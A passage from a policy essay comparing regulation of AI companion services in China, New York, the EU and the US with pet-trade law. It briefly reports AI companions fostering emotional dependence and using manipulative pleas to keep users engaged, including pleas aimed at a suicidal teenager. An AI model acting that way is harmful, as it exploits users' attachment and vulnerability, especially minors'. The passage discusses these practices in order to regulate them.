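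The central prohibition is less clear. In Geopolitechs' translation, it bars providers from excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence "and" harming their real relationships. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) has "or" instead of "and". The rule will catch far fewer companies if a regulator has to show damage to a user's relationships than if inducing dependence is enough. The rules encourage services for older people, and the final version dropped the draft's ban on simulating their relatives, so China hasn't turned against companionship as such.

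China's fines are small, reaching 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). New York can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, so a hundred violations could cost a company $2.5 million. Chinese companies probably worry more about having a service suspended than about the fines. Their caution has a downside, because adults lost companions that the rules did not forbid when Doubao and Qwen shut down their customised characters.

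The EU has no law specifically on AI companions. Bennett School's commentary criticises the AI Act's prohibitions for focusing on workplaces and schools, but it is the ban on emotion recognition that has this focus. The act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques in any setting, and the exploitation of people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. These two bans apply only where the practice distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A plea that keeps somebody talking for an extra 26 seconds, as in De Freitas's experiment, would hardly meet those conditions, but months of pleas aimed at a suicidal teenager might.

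In October 2025, US senators proposed the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors nationwide and require age checks and regular disclosure for everyone. A year later, according to ABC News, Congress had still done little to regulate AI, and President Trump had warned the states against doing so.

### Why pet law is a poor model

Governments regulate the pet trade too, but mostly for the animals' sake. In England, a licensed breeder may not sell a puppy younger than eight weeks, or breed from a dog whose build or health is likely to harm it or its offspring. Since 2020, commercial sellers there have been allowed to sell puppies and kittens under six months old only if they bred the animals themselves, a rule meant to put puppy farms out of business. California bans pet shops from selling dogs, cats and rabbits, though shelters can use the shops to find homes for animals.

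Buyers get some protection. In California, someone who buys a puppy from a commercial breeder can claim a refund or vet's costs if it was already ill when sold. But no regulator checks whether a breed is too lovable or whether owners will miss their dogs too much. The animal can suffer and can't complain to anyone, whereas the law assumes that buyers can look after their own interests and that loving a dog does them no harm.

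Copying this approach would give users of AI companions very little protection. If a companion has no feelings, it does not need protecting, and it is the user whose interests conflict with the seller's. Rules on gambling or consumer credit are a closer parallel, because businesses in those markets can profit from a customer's weakness.

One rule on pets does deal with an owner's attachment. Some American shops used to lease expensive puppies to customers, who could lose the dog if they missed a payment. Families will give up a lot to keep a dog, so it was unusually effective security for a debt. California has made such contracts void since 2018. Adam's Law similarly bars AI companions from asking a child for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship. Adults should have the same protection, since they have more money to lose.
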